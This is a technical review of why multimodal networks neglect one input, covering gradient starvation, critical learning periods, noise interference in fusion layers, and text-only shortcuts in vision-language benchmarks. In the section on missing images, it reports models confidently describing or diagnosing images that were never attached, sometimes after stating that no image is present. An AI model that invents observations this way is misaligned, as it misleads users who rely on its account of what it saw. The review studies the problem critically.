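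In a linear network, which has no nonlinear responses at all, one can calculate the delay. Suppose the robot must predict a number y, the distance to push, from an image measurement A and a point-cloud measurement B. The true rule is y = A + 3B, with A having a variance of 4 and B a variance of 1. Each branch has two weights, and all four start at a small value ε:

prediction = a₁a₂A + b₁b₂B

The loss is the squared error. At first the weights on A grow exponentially at the rate c(A), the covariance of A with y, and those on B at the rate c(B). If A has the larger covariance, the network learns it first, at a time t(A) of about ln(1/ε)/c(A). The weights on B are still small then, and from that point they can only respond to the error that A leaves. They grow at the rate r, the covariance of B with that remaining error. Adding up the two stages gives

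t(B) / t(A) = 1 + [c(A) − c(B)] / r

which becomes exact as ε approaches zero.

When A and B are uncorrelated, c(A) is 4 while c(B) and r are both 3, so the network takes a third longer to learn B than A. It therefore learns the less useful input first, since B explains 9 units of the variance in y and A only 4. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) reports this pattern, known as *superficial modality preference*, in a toy task with two sensors. The order also depends on the units of measurement. Dividing A by 2 reduces its variance to 1 and its covariance with y to 2, and the network then learns B first. Nazabal's team found a similar sensitivity to scale in autoencoders.

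In this example, correlation makes B take longer to learn, because A can then substitute for part of B. If the correlation is 0.5, learning B takes 2.3 times as long as learning A, and if it is 0.9, about 9 times as long. Without any correlation, r equals c(B), so A doesn't slow B down, and B comes second only because it was slower from the beginning.

*Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) gives a common version of the starvation argument, using a model that adds a text part and an image part, where the text has much less noise. The text part quickly drives the error towards zero, and the gradient for the image encoder vanishes with it. But text can only remove the error it can explain, so if the image holds separate information about the target, some error remains for the image encoder to learn from. With logistic loss, the image encoder can still lose much of that signal, because a confident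 and correct score shrinks the gradient for every parameter.

In a linear network, later fusion also lengthens the phase in which the network has learned only one input. With late fusion, all of the slow branch's layers grow separately from near zero. If the branches merge earlier, they share the layers after that point. Learning the fast input enlarges the shared weights, and the slow input's gradient passes through them, so the slow input's own weights then grow faster. If the inputs merge in the first layer, the weights on A and B grow together from the start. Nonlinear networks follow this pattern only in some settings.

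### Critical learning periods

In biology, a critical period is a stretch of early development during which a temporary problem with one of the senses can do permanent damage. A child whose eye problem goes uncorrected for too long may never see well with that eye. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2022) looked for the same effect in artificial networks, using inputs that were equally easy and equally informative.

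In one experiment, researchers split each photo in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, into left and right halves. Each half went into its own pathway of an 18-layer image network, which added the two sets of features together partway through. The researchers blurred the right half early in training by reducing its resolution fourfold, then restored it and trained for another 180 epochs, or passes through the data. Because the two halves were otherwise equivalent, any lasting imbalance had to come from the early blur.

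To measure the imbalance, they held one half of the photo fixed, varied the other, and recorded how much each unit near the output changed. After normal training, most units responded about equally to both halves. After a long enough blur, they responded almost only to the left half, even though the right half had been sharp for 180 epochs. Accuracy on the test photos also fell permanently, and it fell further with longer blurs. The drop in accuracy was less dramatic than the change inside the network, since half a photo is often enough to recognise a car or a dog. In a related family of networks, deeper ones lost more accuracy.

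In another experiment, both halves were sharp during the early phase but came from different photos, and the network had to classify one half, chosen at random. Each pathway could still learn to recognise objects, but combining them had no benefit. If the early phase was long enough, the units stayed specialised in one half even after both halves came from the same photo again.

The damage was greater when the task needed both inputs together. Kleinman and colleagues trained a transformer to recognise human actions from two frames of a video. The model can detect motion only by comparing the frames. Mismatching the frames for 20 of the 120 epochs reduced final accuracy by up to 20%, depending on when the mismatch occurred.

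Changing the training task removed most of the effect. The network first learned to reconstruct three quarters of the image patches from the remaining quarter, which rewarded it for using one frame to fill in the other. It then trained briefly on the action labels. The resulting network was much more robust to an early mismatch, even though the mismatch lasted for 200 of 800 epochs, a larger share of training than before. The result supports the explanation that inputs compete when each can lower the loss without the other. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the task, because the schedule and length of training also changed.

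*Adaptive Unimodal Regulation for Balanced Multimodal Information Acquisition* (2025) extends the idea to ordinary multimodal training. It calls the early phase the *prime learning window* and reports considerable gains from balancing how much the model learns from each input during that window.

The photo experiments show that a network may fail to recover from an early imbalance, but they create that imbalance by blurring an input on purpose, which nobody does in normal training. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) similarly attributes critical periods in linear networks to "manufactured defects" in one half of the network. The experiments don't show that ordinary training produces an imbalance as large as a fourfold blur does, and Kleinman and colleagues left inputs that differ in difficulty or usefulness to later work.

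### When the delay becomes permanent

The error-signal derivation implies only that the slower encoder learns slowly, so it could still catch up. In linear networks it often does. Kleinman and colleagues also calculated that in a two-layer linear network, a missing sensor keeps the network from learning to use another sensor early in training, but the network later reaches the best solution. Their nonlinear networks did not recover this way. In a one-layer linear network with uncorrelated inputs, removing a sensor never affected the others.

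*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) studied deeper linear networks, in which two four-layer pathways received the same input and their outputs were added. Blocking one pathway for the first 150 epochs left the other to learn every feature. Blocking it for the same length of time late in training changed almost nothing. In both cases, the network as a whole ended up computing the same function. The pathway blocked early never recovered, but this didn't reduce accuracy because the other pathway had access to all the same information.

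Lasting errors also require that the network can fit its training data in several ways. In a separate experiment, Kleinman and colleagues trained linear networks on one table of numbers, then had them fill in a simpler table of 10,000 numbers from a sample of its entries. With 2,000 known entries, a long first stage permanently increased a three-layer network's error on the missing ones. With 3,000 or 4,000 known entries, the harm disappeared. When data were scarce, many tables fitted the known entries, and early training influenced which one the network learned.

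Two inputs can create the same ambiguity. If a linear layer is fitted to the 512 image features of the robot's controller with only 300 training examples, it has more weights than examples, so the image branch can usually fit every target exactly, including the part that depends on the point cloud. No error then remains, so the rate r in the timing formula drops to zero and the wait becomes infinite, even though the point cloud would have helped on new examples. The linear network neglects the point cloud permanently because it has overfitted the faster input. The glare blocks also stop protecting against neglect if the image encoder memorises them from some irrelevant detail, such as a scratch on the table, because their error signal fades too.

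Under logistic loss, the error signal never reaches zero at a finite score, but waiting for the height encoder to learn from what remains is impractical. If colour has a single weight that grows at a rate equal to the error signal, the score reaches 4 after 58 units of time and 8 after 2,988. The total error signal that the height encoder has received from these blocks equals the score, so that total takes 52 times as long to reach 8 as to reach 4, and most training runs will have ended by then.

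Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, can make a network neglect the weaker input even at the best solution, not just earlier in training. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves a version of this for two-class problems and very wide networks, whose outputs are nearly linear in their parameters. When two features interact, strengthening the stronger one reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. In the example of the robot with one weight per branch, colour at strength 1 and height at strength 0.5 contribute to the score in the ratio 4 to 1 under weight decay, the square of the ratio of their strengths. Doubling the strength of colour makes the ratio 16 to 1, because colour can now supply the same score with a smaller weight.

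This theorem and the critical-period experiments describe different ways a network can come to neglect an input. The very wide networks, trained with weight decay, have only one optimum, so an early deficit cannot change where training ends. The photo networks were not guaranteed to have a single optimum, and their training history did affect the result.

*Gradient Starvation* also includes a small experiment with a two-layer network and two classes of points in a plane. In one version, telling the classes apart required both coordinates, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both. In the other, the points were shifted slightly so that the horizontal coordinate alone could separate the classes by a narrow margin, and the network ignored the vertical coordinate. Longer training did not make the network use it, and neither did weight decay, dropout of individual units or a different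 training algorithm.

Ignoring a weak feature can help if the strong feature is as reliable in use as it was in training, because the network avoids fitting noise in the weak one. It does harm when the strong feature stops being reliable, which the same paper tests on handwritten digits coloured red or green. The network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of training examples but only 10% of test examples. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a network that recognised every shape correctly would score 75%. Ordinary training reached 23.7%, compared with 73.0% for a network given only grey digits.

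Replacing weight decay with a penalty on large scores raised the result to 68.4%. The network still learned the colour cue. When the test images contained colour but no digit, both networks gave the wrong answer that the colour indicated. The ordinary network did so with complete confidence and the penalised one with less, so shape could outweigh colour when a digit was present. The experiment tests competition between features of the same image, not between separate sensors. The researchers also chose the strength of the penalty using the test conditions, which someone who doesn't know how the colours will change couldn't do.

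## How noise from one input can spoil another inside shared neurons

Gradient starvation explains the neglect of an input as a shortage of training signal. Chaudhuri and colleagues instead propose that neurons in the fusion layers mix useful features of one input with noise from another, and that the network can't remove the noise without losing the useful features too. In their account, the noise also cancels the useful information in the input it came from, so that input stops contributing.

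### Neurons that respond to several features

A feature here is a property of the input, such as "the block is blue", and a polysemantic neuron responds to several features. A common explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that some features must then overlap, because a space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. Reading one feature also picks up any that overlap with it, which is called interference.

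A polysemantic neuron does not always cause interference. Suppose one neuron outputs c + n and another c − n, where c is colour from the image and n is noise from the point cloud. Both are polysemantic, but the next layer can add them and recover colour exactly.

The trouble starts when colour and noise share a single neuron. Let c be +1 for a push to the right and −1 for a push to the left, let n have mean 0 and variance 1, and let the neuron output w(c + n) as its estimate of the correct push. The average squared error is

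(1 − w)² + w²

which is smallest at w = ½, where it equals ½. A smaller weight lets through less noise but also less colour, and a larger weight does the reverse. If a second neuron carried n alone, the network could subtract the noise and bring the error to zero.

Chaudhuri and colleagues argue that features share neurons like this even when the layer has enough neurons to keep them separate. They attribute this to training's bias towards low-rank features. If gradient updates stay within a few independent directions, features from different inputs have to share those directions.

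The theorem behind this step is weaker than the argument. It bounds the distance between a group of weights and the directions that training favours by γ^(−1/n), where γ is the number of features per dimension in the group and n is the number of training steps. The bound is smaller for crowded weights, which the paper takes as a sign that training favours them. But with four features per dimension, the bound is 0.25 after one step, 0.87 after ten and 0.999 after a thousand. With one feature per dimension it is always 1, so the two bounds are nearly equal after any realistic amount of training. The theorem also assumes that every feature holds the same amount of unique information about the label, and the paper leaves the unequal case to future work.

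### How often features of different inputs collide

The first lemma concerns the fraction p of neurons that mix features from different inputs. For m inputs, it states that

p ≥ m(m − 1) d² / D²

where d is the length of the shortest encoder output and D is the total length of all of them. If all the encoders have outputs of equal length, D is md and the bound simplifies to (m − 1)/m. That gives 0.50 for two inputs, 0.67 for three and 0.75 for four.

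The paper describes this growth as quadratic, but only the factor m(m − 1) grows quadratically. The denominator also grows as encoders are added, so each new input raises the bound by less than the one before. The bound would grow quadratically only if D and d stayed fixed, which would mean shrinking the other encoders to make room for each new one.

The proof calculates the chance that two randomly chosen features come from different inputs. It doesn't account for how many neurons the layer has, what training does, or whether a neuron responds to two features at all. For the robot with 512 image numbers and 128 point-cloud numbers, the bound is 0.08, while the actual share of pairs from different inputs is 0.32. The lemma is better described as an estimate of how often a collision would involve two inputs if collisions happened at random.

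### The definition of conjugate features

To get from shared neurons to a silenced input, the theory relies on what it calls *conjugate features*. These are two features z and z* of the same input, at least one of which helps predict the label y, that cancel each other out when taken together. Formally, the paper requires

I(z; y) + I(z*; y) = 0 and I(zz*; y) = 0

No pair of features satisfies the definition as written. Mutual information is never negative, so the first sum can be zero only if both terms are zero. In that case, neither feature holds any information about the label, which contradicts the requirement that at least one of them does.

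One possible fix is to replace the information terms with signed contributions to a neuron's output. If height adds some amount to the output and its conjugate subtracts the same amount, the neuron passes on nothing about height. The proof of the interference theorem uses this reading when it adds a large negative response to a large positive one and sets the total to zero. However, the proof shows only that the responses have opposite signs, not that they are equal in size.

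This interpretation is consistent, but it requires very unusual noise. To cancel the height signal on every block, the noise would have to equal minus that signal, so one could work out the height from the noise alone. Noise that is independent of the label can weaken a signal but not erase it. For example, if height contributes +1 or −1 and the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the total still has the right sign for 84% of blocks.

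The proof's conclusion that the gradient is zero doesn't follow from the neuron's output being zero. A linear neuron with all its weights at zero also outputs zero, but its gradient is the error times the input, which is usually not zero, so the neuron can still start learning.

The theory does not prove that shared neurons must lead to collapse, because the flaw affects the interference theorem, the only step connecting the two. The collision lemma and the results on rank don't use the definition, so the flaw doesn't affect them. It also doesn't affect the weaker claim that noise in a shared neuron makes an input less valuable, and so easier for training to ignore.

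It isn't clear which input should suffer. In their paper, Chaudhuri and colleagues say the noisy one collapses. In the slides for their conference talk, they say more noise in a neuron leads to the collapse of the modality whose useful features that neuron is supposed to encode. In the example with colour and point-cloud noise, the model would neglect the point cloud according to the paper and the image according to the slides.

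### Two ways to separate the features

The simpler remedy is cross-modal knowledge distillation. Before fusion, the engineer trains the encoder of the input that would collapse (the student) to produce features close to those of an input that survives (the teacher). In theory, the student has to separate out its noise to match the teacher, which frees directions for useful features.

Distillation trains the student to encode only the information that the two inputs share. In the XOR workshop, height doesn't predict colour, so a point-cloud encoder learns nothing about height from training to match features that encode colour. The method may therefore do little for unique information or synergy, which are the reasons to add a second input.

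Explicit Basis Reallocation (EBR) works during joint training and leaves the fusion module as it is. It adds a small network to each encoder that compresses the features into a shorter code and then expands them to their original length. Another network, the discriminator, looks at a code and guesses which modality it came from. Training alternates between two goals every ten epochs, with these updates:

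- The discriminator changes its weights to guess the modality more accurately.
- The encoders and compressing layers change theirs to lower the task loss and to make the discriminator's guesses worse.
- The expanding layers change theirs only to lower the task loss.

Codes that the discriminator can't tell apart should contain less noise specific to one input. They could also lose useful information specific to that input, and only the task loss discourages this. As an added safeguard, the slides describe stopping the discriminator's training when accuracy on held-out data starts to fall.

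### Results on hospital records and digits

The main experiments use MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital records with about 180,000 patients. The inputs include clinical notes, lab values, diagnoses and medications. One task is to predict whether a patient dies within 90 days of discharge, and the other is to predict readmission within 15 days. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Chaudhuri's team took three existing models and replaced the encoder of the input that would otherwise collapse:

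| Model | Death: original | Distilled | EBR | Readmission: original | Distilled | EBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grape | 0.884 | 0.901 | 0.910 | 0.709 | 0.723 | 0.749 |
| M3Care | 0.890 | 0.895 | 0.899 | 0.707 | 0.708 | 0.730 |
| MUSE | 0.920 | 0.935 | 0.938 | 0.735 | 0.740 | 0.760 |

Both remedies helped in every case, and EBR always helped more. But the gains are modest, and the paper does not report how much the results varied between runs for this comparison.

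The results of distillation also depended on the order of the teachers. With MUSE on the death task, ordering the teachers from weakest to strongest gave 0.935. Using only the strongest teacher gave 0.920, no better than skipping distillation. Using all teachers at once gave 0.910, a random order 0.901, and strongest to weakest 0.865. Only the weakest-to-strongest order beat the undistilled model. The team chose it based on these scores and then reported the same score in the main comparison, which probably overstates the method's performance.

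EBR can also handle missing inputs. It ranks the modalities by how similar their codes are and replaces a missing code with the closest available one. With 10% to 70% of inputs missing, its average AUC for predicting death was 0.853, compared with 0.824 for MUSE. In a test with four inputs, substitution scored 0.783, models trained specifically for the remaining inputs scored 0.784, and filling the gap with zeros scored 0.511.

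The second dataset, avMNIST, pairs 1,500 images of digits with recordings of spoken digits. When 95% of the test recordings were missing, EBR reached 95.3% accuracy and MUSE 94.2%. One percentage point is at most 15 examples. With so little audio at test time, the result mostly reflects how well the models classify the images.

Better scores do not show that the proposed mechanism is right, so the team also tried to measure it in the appendices. In one test, they trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which modality the network had learned, then applied it to the fusion layers. The average cross-entropy was 5.66 for the ordinary model, 2.09 after distillation and 0.59 with EBR, and the team interprets a high value as a sign of mixed neurons. But with two modalities, a classifier that gives each a 50% probability scores 0.69. A value of 5.66 means the classifier was confident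 and wrong, and 0.59 is close to the score for guessing, so these numbers don't measure mixing in any straightforward way.

Measurements of rank, the number of independent directions in the fused features, give better support. The team forced models to give more weight to the input they would otherwise neglect. In a generative model trained on pairs of digit images, the rank fell from 477 to 96, well below the 198 of a single-input model. Distillation kept it at 270 and EBR at 395. A model trained by contrastive learning, which pulls matching inputs together, showed the same ordering. Shifting weight towards one input shouldn't by itself push the rank below what that input reaches alone, so something in joint training had damaged its features. Either noise or a lack of training could have caused the damage.

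### Raising the rank directly

If low rank is the problem, one could try to raise it without considering noise. *Countering Multi-modal Representation Collapse through Rank-targeted Fusion* (Kim, Kokilepersaud and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that predict later actions from the start of a video. It uses effective rank, which depends on how evenly the features spread over their directions. Two equally strong directions give an effective rank of 2, and a 90:10 split gives 1.38.

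The fusion module scores each channel (one entry of a feature vector) by how much it contributes to the main directions of variation. It then blends the lowest-scoring channels with the matching channels of the other modality, in learned proportions. A theorem gives conditions under which this raises the effective rank, including that the replacement channels differ enough from the main directions and that the change is not negligible.

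None of the conditions involves the labels. Filling the weak channels with random numbers could also raise the effective rank, and if Chaudhuri's theory is right, the added noise would make collapse more likely. A higher rank is therefore useful only if the new directions contain information relevant to the task, which the theorem can't guarantee.

The experiments are more encouraging. On DARai, a set of videos of daily activities, the model saw the first 30% of a video and predicted the next 10%. Colour video alone gave 44.0% accuracy. Adding depth without the blending step (plain fusion) lowered this to 35.3%, while adding it with the step raised it to 46.3%. Most of the blending step's 11-point gain over plain fusion came from undoing the harm, and only about two points were an improvement on colour alone. When the model saw just 20% of the video, plain fusion did no harm. Accuracy was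 31.5% with colour alone, 31.8% with plain fusion and 33.4% with the blending step.

However, an earlier fusion method called AFFT was more accurate in five of eight settings on NTURGBD, another set of action videos, and in seven of eight on DARai when the second input came from a motion sensor instead of a depth camera. On a third dataset, UTKinect, the scores listed for fusion without the blending step are identical to those for colour alone in all eight settings, so the large gain reported there may come partly from adding depth rather than from blending.

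Kim and colleagues also tried projecting both inputs into a shared space before blending. This lowered accuracy in 30 of 32 comparisons and roughly halved it on NTURGBD. They attribute the drop to the projection removing differences between the inputs that fusion could have used. EBR takes a related risk when it makes codes indistinguishable, but it expands them again afterwards and trains them differently, so this result doesn't show that EBR fails.

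### Interference or starvation?

Later papers disagree about whether Chaudhuri's account describes a cause separate from conflicting gradients. Li and colleagues list it alongside conflicting gradients, but *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion* (2026), which distils into the weaker encoder before fusion, treats it as a theory of them.

Chaudhuri's experiments do not separate this interference from gradient starvation. The clearest one compares linear readouts on hospital records. In its contrastive version, the loss for the neglected encoder rose from 27.7 with two modalities to 167.3 with five, while the loss for the comparison encoder stayed below 10. But the comparison encoder was also trained on its own loss, so it kept receiving gradient after the fused prediction had become accurate. Starvation would therefore produce the same gap,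 and would widen it as more inputs helped to fit the labels. Distillation is equally ambiguous, because it gives the weak encoder a training signal that doesn't depend on the fused error.

The two accounts differ more clearly on what a neglected encoder contains. A probe should still find good features in the encoder if noise in the fusion layers masks them, but it should find few if the encoder received too little training signal to learn them.

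Khan, Islam and Iqbal (2026), in *Strong Fused Performance Can Mask Branch Collapse in a Dual-View Heart-Sound Classifier*, ran this kind of test on a model that receives each heart recording as both a raw waveform and a spectrogram, which shows its frequencies over time. Blanking the spectrogram changed the test AUC by only 0.00005. A probe on the spectrogram branch scored at most 0.04 higher than one on an untrained copy with the same starting weights. Yet the branch reached 0.930 when trained alone, so it could learn from the spectrogram.

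That result favours starvation as the explanation, since the branch had almost no readable features for noise to mask. Two other experiments also favour it. Starting the joint model from separately trained branches restored most of its use of the spectrogram, without any special treatment of noise. When Khan and colleagues moved a strong artificial cue from one view to the other, the model could switch to the branch that received it.

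The evidence comes from one architecture, and the full pattern appeared on only one of three datasets. Both views also come from the same recording, so the spectrogram may have little to add, and restoring its use had no demonstrated benefit over averaging the scores of two separate models. The probe also does not completely rule out Chaudhuri's theory, because under that theory crowded fusion layers also send poor gradients back to the encoder. A cleaner test would freeze two well-trained encoders, so that neither could end up undertrained, add noise to one, and check whether a newly trained fusion head uses that encoder's features less than it should.

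*Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (2026) finds that language models that take inputs other than text encode details specific to an image or a sound but do not use them in their answers. An undertrained encoder can't explain this. The paper attributes the failure to the decoder rather than to noise, because the decoder, which produces the answer, can use only the information that lies along directions aligned with text.

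## Vision-language models that answer from the text

A language prior is a model's tendency to answer a question about an image from the wording and general knowledge alone. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) measured how accurate such answers could be on VQA, then a standard set of questions about photos. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is". For questions beginning "Do you see a", always answering "yes" was right 87% of the time, partly because the people who wrote the questions were looking at the photos and tended to ask about things in them.

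VQA v2 pairs most questions with two similar photos that have different answers. Workers chose the second photo from 24 near matches, but found no suitable one for 22% of the questions. MCB, which won the 2016 VQA competition, scored 60.4% on the original test questions and 54.2% on the balanced ones. A question-only model fell from 48.2% to 41.4%. MCB's lead over that model was about 12 points before balancing and 13 after, so the wording of the questions had inflated its score, but it was not ignoring the photos.

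Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, made the wording misleading instead of uninformative. They re-sorted the questions so that the common answers to each type of question differed between training and testing. In one version, "tennis" was the commonest answer to "What sport" questions in training and "skiing" in testing. The new split of VQA v2, called VQA-CP v2, lowered every model's accuracy:

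| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 43.0% | 16.0% |
| SAN, which uses attention over the image | 52.0% | 25.0% |
| MCB | 59.7% | 36.3% |

On yes-or-no questions, MCB scored 41.0%, which is worse than random guessing. Even a model that combined both inputs sensibly would lose some accuracy here, because the question's wording helped to predict the answer in training. But SAN lost 27 points, as many as the question-only model, which strongly suggests that much of its score came from the wording.

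Those models learned their priors from the VQA training set. A modern vision-language model usually starts from a language model trained on a large part of the internet, so it has a prior before it trains on any images, and gradient starvation can set in from the start. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) similarly argues that a trained model that ignores images can come close to the lowest possible training loss. How close depends on the data. Across the ten domains in the paper, the image raised accuracy by between 1 and 77 points.

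Benchmarks vary just as widely. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracy of 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which has college-level questions. It attributes these scores to questions whose wording gives away the answer and questions that test only general knowledge. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), by contrast, removing the image lowered the scores of six open models by 34 to 61 points on the easiest version of the benchmark's questions.

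### Answers about missing images

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked commercial models about images without attaching them. Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to car number plates. They call a confident description of a missing image a mirage. GPT-5 judged the replies and counted one as a mirage if it neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed uncertainty.

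The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When asked to estimate the size of a crowd, Gemini 3 Pro reported exactly 98 people. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. The companies' chat interfaces produced fewer mirages than direct access to the same models, except when the prompt stated that it had one attachment.

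Small changes in wording can affect whether a model diagnoses a missing image. In a follow-up on newer models, *Hearsay* (2026) found that Claude diagnosed melanoma in 94% of replies when the prompt said "skin mole", but refused every time when it said "skin lesion". GPT-5.4 did not show this pattern. Some replies also stated in prose that there was no image but still filled in a diagnosis. A judge that reads only the prose, as GPT-5 did for Phantom-0, could pass such a reply as honest.

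A model can invent an answer when the image is missing and still use the image when it is there, so a high mirage rate is not evidence of modality collapse. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* offers a simpler explanation, which is that the training data never contain absent or mismatched images, so nothing teaches the model to object. This fits an experiment in *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) that let seven open models answer "unknown". Gemma-3-12B chose "unknown" 78% of the time when the input was three-quarters random noise, but never when there was no image.

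### What the mirage score measures

Asadi and colleagues also removed the images from six established benchmarks. Three were general (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME) and three were medical or biological (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM). For each model and benchmark they computed

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

On average, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro kept 70–80% of their accuracy. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks towards the top.

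These figures overstate how much the text gives away, because the score doesn't subtract chance. Suppose a model answers four-option questions with 50% accuracy without images and 75% with them. Its mirage score is 67%. But guessing alone would give 25%, so the model has kept only half of its above-chance accuracy:

(50 − 25) / (75 − 25) = 50%

The problem is worse when questions have fewer answer options. VQA-RAD consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that scored 50% without the image by guessing at random, and 70% with it, would get a mirage score of 71%, even though it used no information from the text.

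Asadi and colleagues report enough raw counts to make the correction for three models on three benchmarks. In the last column below, the assumed number of options per question is five for MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM and four for MMMU-Pro.

| Model and benchmark | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Share of above-chance accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, MicroVQA | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
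| GPT-5.1, MedXpertQA-MM | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| GPT-5.1, MMMU-Pro | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MicroVQA | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MedXpertQA-MM | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MMMU-Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MicroVQA | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MedXpertQA-MM | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MMMU-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |

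The text still accounts for much of the score, often about half. But Gemini 3 Pro's results contradict one of the study's main claims, that every model scored more without images than it gained from having them. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32 points without images and gained another 37 with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 38 and gained 40.

*Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) applies the same correction to a smaller model and shows that the uncorrected ratio can hide a large difference between benchmarks. The uncorrected ratios are similar for BLINK, a test of visual perception (0.83), and the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a set of maths problems with diagrams (0.85). After the correction, the ratio is 0.27 for BLINK and 0.66 for MathVerse.

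### A text-only model against radiologists

In *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 public questions and answers from ReXVQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. The model cannot process images, yet on the held-out test it beat all the frontier models they compared it with and outscored the radiologists by more than 10% on average.

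This result seriously undermines ReXVQA, since a model can evidently score high on it without seeing any X-rays. As with any single-input baseline, we can learn much less from it about models that do receive the images. The small model was also trained on 100,000 questions in the same format, so it could learn which kinds of answer are more often correct on the benchmark.

Asadi and colleagues also compared two ways of leaving out the image. In *mirage mode*, they gave GPT-5.1 the question as though an image were attached. In *guess mode*, they told it that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Accuracy was lower in guess mode on all three benchmarks. Across the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, accuracy was higher in mirage mode for 23, higher in guess mode for five, and tied for two.

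They infer that the model has two modes, and that answering as if it had an image lets it use patterns it doesn't use when guessing. This is possible, but the guess-mode prompt also required a written reason, so the two conditions differed in more than whether the model was told the image was missing. Either way, benchmark designers often screen out questions by asking a model to guess without the image, and this may miss questions the model can answer when the prompt doesn't mention that the image is missing.

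Asadi and colleagues' screening method, B-Clean, deletes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly in mirage mode. It removed about three quarters of each of three benchmarks. Some of those correct answers must have been lucky, since if three models guessed independently, at least one would be right on 49% of five-option questions and 58% of four-option questions. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, the three models scored between 15% and 23% with images, close to the 20% expected from guessing. The researchers treat the cleaned benchmark as a fairer test of vision, but the low scores don't show that the models can't use the images, because deleting every question that some model got right also leaves behind the hardest questions and any with wrong labels.

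The study establishes that a high score on these benchmarks is weak evidence of visual ability. It does not claim that models never use images, and its results rule that out, since adding the image raises scores by 17 to 40 points across the nine comparisons in the table.

### Using the image, but only coarsely

Lan and colleagues removed or altered the photos in POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a named object is in a photo. Without the photo, every model fell to near chance, so they all depended on it. But accuracy fell by only about 3% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-4B when a random 75% of the image tokens were deleted. These tokens are the feature vectors, usually a few hundred or more, that represent an image in a vision-language model. One reason for the small drop is that the encoder has already mixed information between patches of the image, so the remaining tokens may still contain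 information from the deleted ones.

Changing the photo itself avoids that problem. Lan and colleagues took photos that did contain the named object and either blacked out its exact outline, blacked out a whole rectangle around it, or used an image generator to replace it with something unrelated. These are the rates at which three of the models still answered "yes":

| Model | Original | Outline blacked out | Rectangle blacked out | Object replaced |
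|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |

The first kind of edit provides weak evidence, since a black shape with the outline of a baseball glove still indicates a baseball glove. The replacements provide stronger evidence because the correct answer is always "no". All six models tested still said "yes" between 27% and 63% of the time.

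The language prior can't be the whole explanation. Lan and colleagues also measured how strongly each model favoured "yes" before answering, and this preference was stronger with the object replaced than with no image. The rest of the photo must have strengthened it, since a baseball field suggests a glove, much as the tray might suggest the mug to a robot. The models were therefore using a shortcut within the image rather than neglecting the image.

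### One image out of several

When a question involves several images, a model can also answer from one and ignore the rest. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ASTERISM*, checked 32,688 questions from 19 public benchmarks for this problem. They first removed 545 questions that four open models all answered correctly from a single image, however the options were ordered. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol then independently examined each remaining question, and a person settled their disagreements. In total, 24.2% of the questions needed at most one image: 21.2% could be answered from a single image and 3.0% from the wording alone. Removing every image, as in the *Mirage* tests, would therefore have missed most of them.

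The audit's judgements agreed with those of human reviewers 82.6% of the time on a sample of 1,000 questions. The reviewers agreed with each other only 82.3% of the time, so more human checking might not have made the audit much more consistent.

To test whether models take the shortcut, Cho and colleagues turned some or all of the images grey and computed a recovery ratio:

(accuracy with one image − accuracy with text only) / (accuracy with all images − accuracy with text only)

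If a model scores 40% from the text alone, 70% with one image and 80% with all the images, the ratio is (70 − 40)/(80 − 40), or 0.75. Unlike the mirage score, this ratio subtracts the text-only accuracy, which removes the effect of both lucky guesses and the language prior.

Across 23 open models, the median ratio was 0.78 on questions that the audit had rejected and 0.18 on those it had kept. That gap mainly validates the audit, which rejected questions because one image or the text was enough to answer them. Grey images are unusual inputs, but replacing them with images from other questions gave a similar gap, 0.65 against 0.14.

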